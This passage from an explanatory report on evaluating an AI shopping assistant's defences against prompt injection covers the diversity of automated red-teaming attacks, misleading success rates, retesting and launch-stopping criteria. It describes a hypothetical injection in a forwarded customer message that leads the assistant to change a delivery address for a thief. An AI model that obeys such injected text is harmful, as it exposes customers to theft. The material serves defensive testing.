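To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained attacks from a separate collection. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool, uses an extra reward for new techniques and reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.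 These results support the explanation, but the scores rely on a model's judgement, and PIPETTE's reward uses the same kind of score.

The experiment was about training, but testing has the same problem. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks, of which 950 use a trick that the model always resists. If half of the other 50 succeed, the attack success rate is 2.5%, even though an attacker who avoids that trick succeeds half the time.

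Developers seldom publish enough to rule this out. *AutoPI* (2026) observes that most earlier tools for automated prompt injection aimed for a high success rate and did not explicitly target variety. It adds that the process for testing Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, but that no categories or coverage figures have been published. OpenAI bases its claim that GPT-Red's attacks are highly diverse on qualitative inspection. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate.

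The shop could therefore group its test attacks by technique and report the success rate for each technique, with the worst result first. If it uses some attacks to improve the system, it should reserve other techniques only for the final test. It should also test against adaptive attackers.

A report of zero successful attacks should include the number of attempts. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. So 300 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of 1%. If the attempts are near copies of one another, that limit applies only to the trick they share.

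Newer models also resist old attacks better. When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against several GPT models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models. A shop that keeps the same test texts for a year may therefore see its score improve without becoming much safer against new attacks.

### Retesting, and when to stop a launch

SecurityBrief UK reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to test with realistic hostile prompts and to repeat the tests as their systems change. For the shop, that means testing again whenever it adds a tool or source, or changes the model, the rules or the credentials.

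If the shop gives version E a tool for changing delivery addresses, refunds would still be safe, but an injection in a message that a customer forwards could send her $5,000 dining set to a thief. The script would then need new calls for this tool, including an address change just before delivery. If the shop instead lets the assistant read the courier's website, the tools stay the same but more strangers can supply text, so the shop should repeat the attacks on the real model with injections placed on that website.

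The scripted calls take few resources, so the shop can run them automatically before every software update. Between tests, the shop should watch its logs. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

Any of these results should stop a launch:

- **A scripted call causes more harm than the business said it could accept.** One such call is enough, because a fixed rule that permits it once will permit it every time.
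- **The harmful calls fail even with the rules switched off.** The test is then broken, and the developer doesn't know whether the rules work.
- **The system leaves more work than staff can handle.** Version E needs 11 extra hours a day. If the shop has only six, employees will be under pressure to approve requests without reading them or to add exceptions to the rules.

If an attack on the real model succeeds, the shop can still launch, provided the resulting harm stays within the accepted limit. Version E is designed on the assumption that this will happen. But if a scripted call opens another customer's record, the shop has to either fix the rule that allowed it and rerun the whole script, or remove the assistant's access to records and let staff answer questions about orders. This applies even if the real model gets a perfect score.
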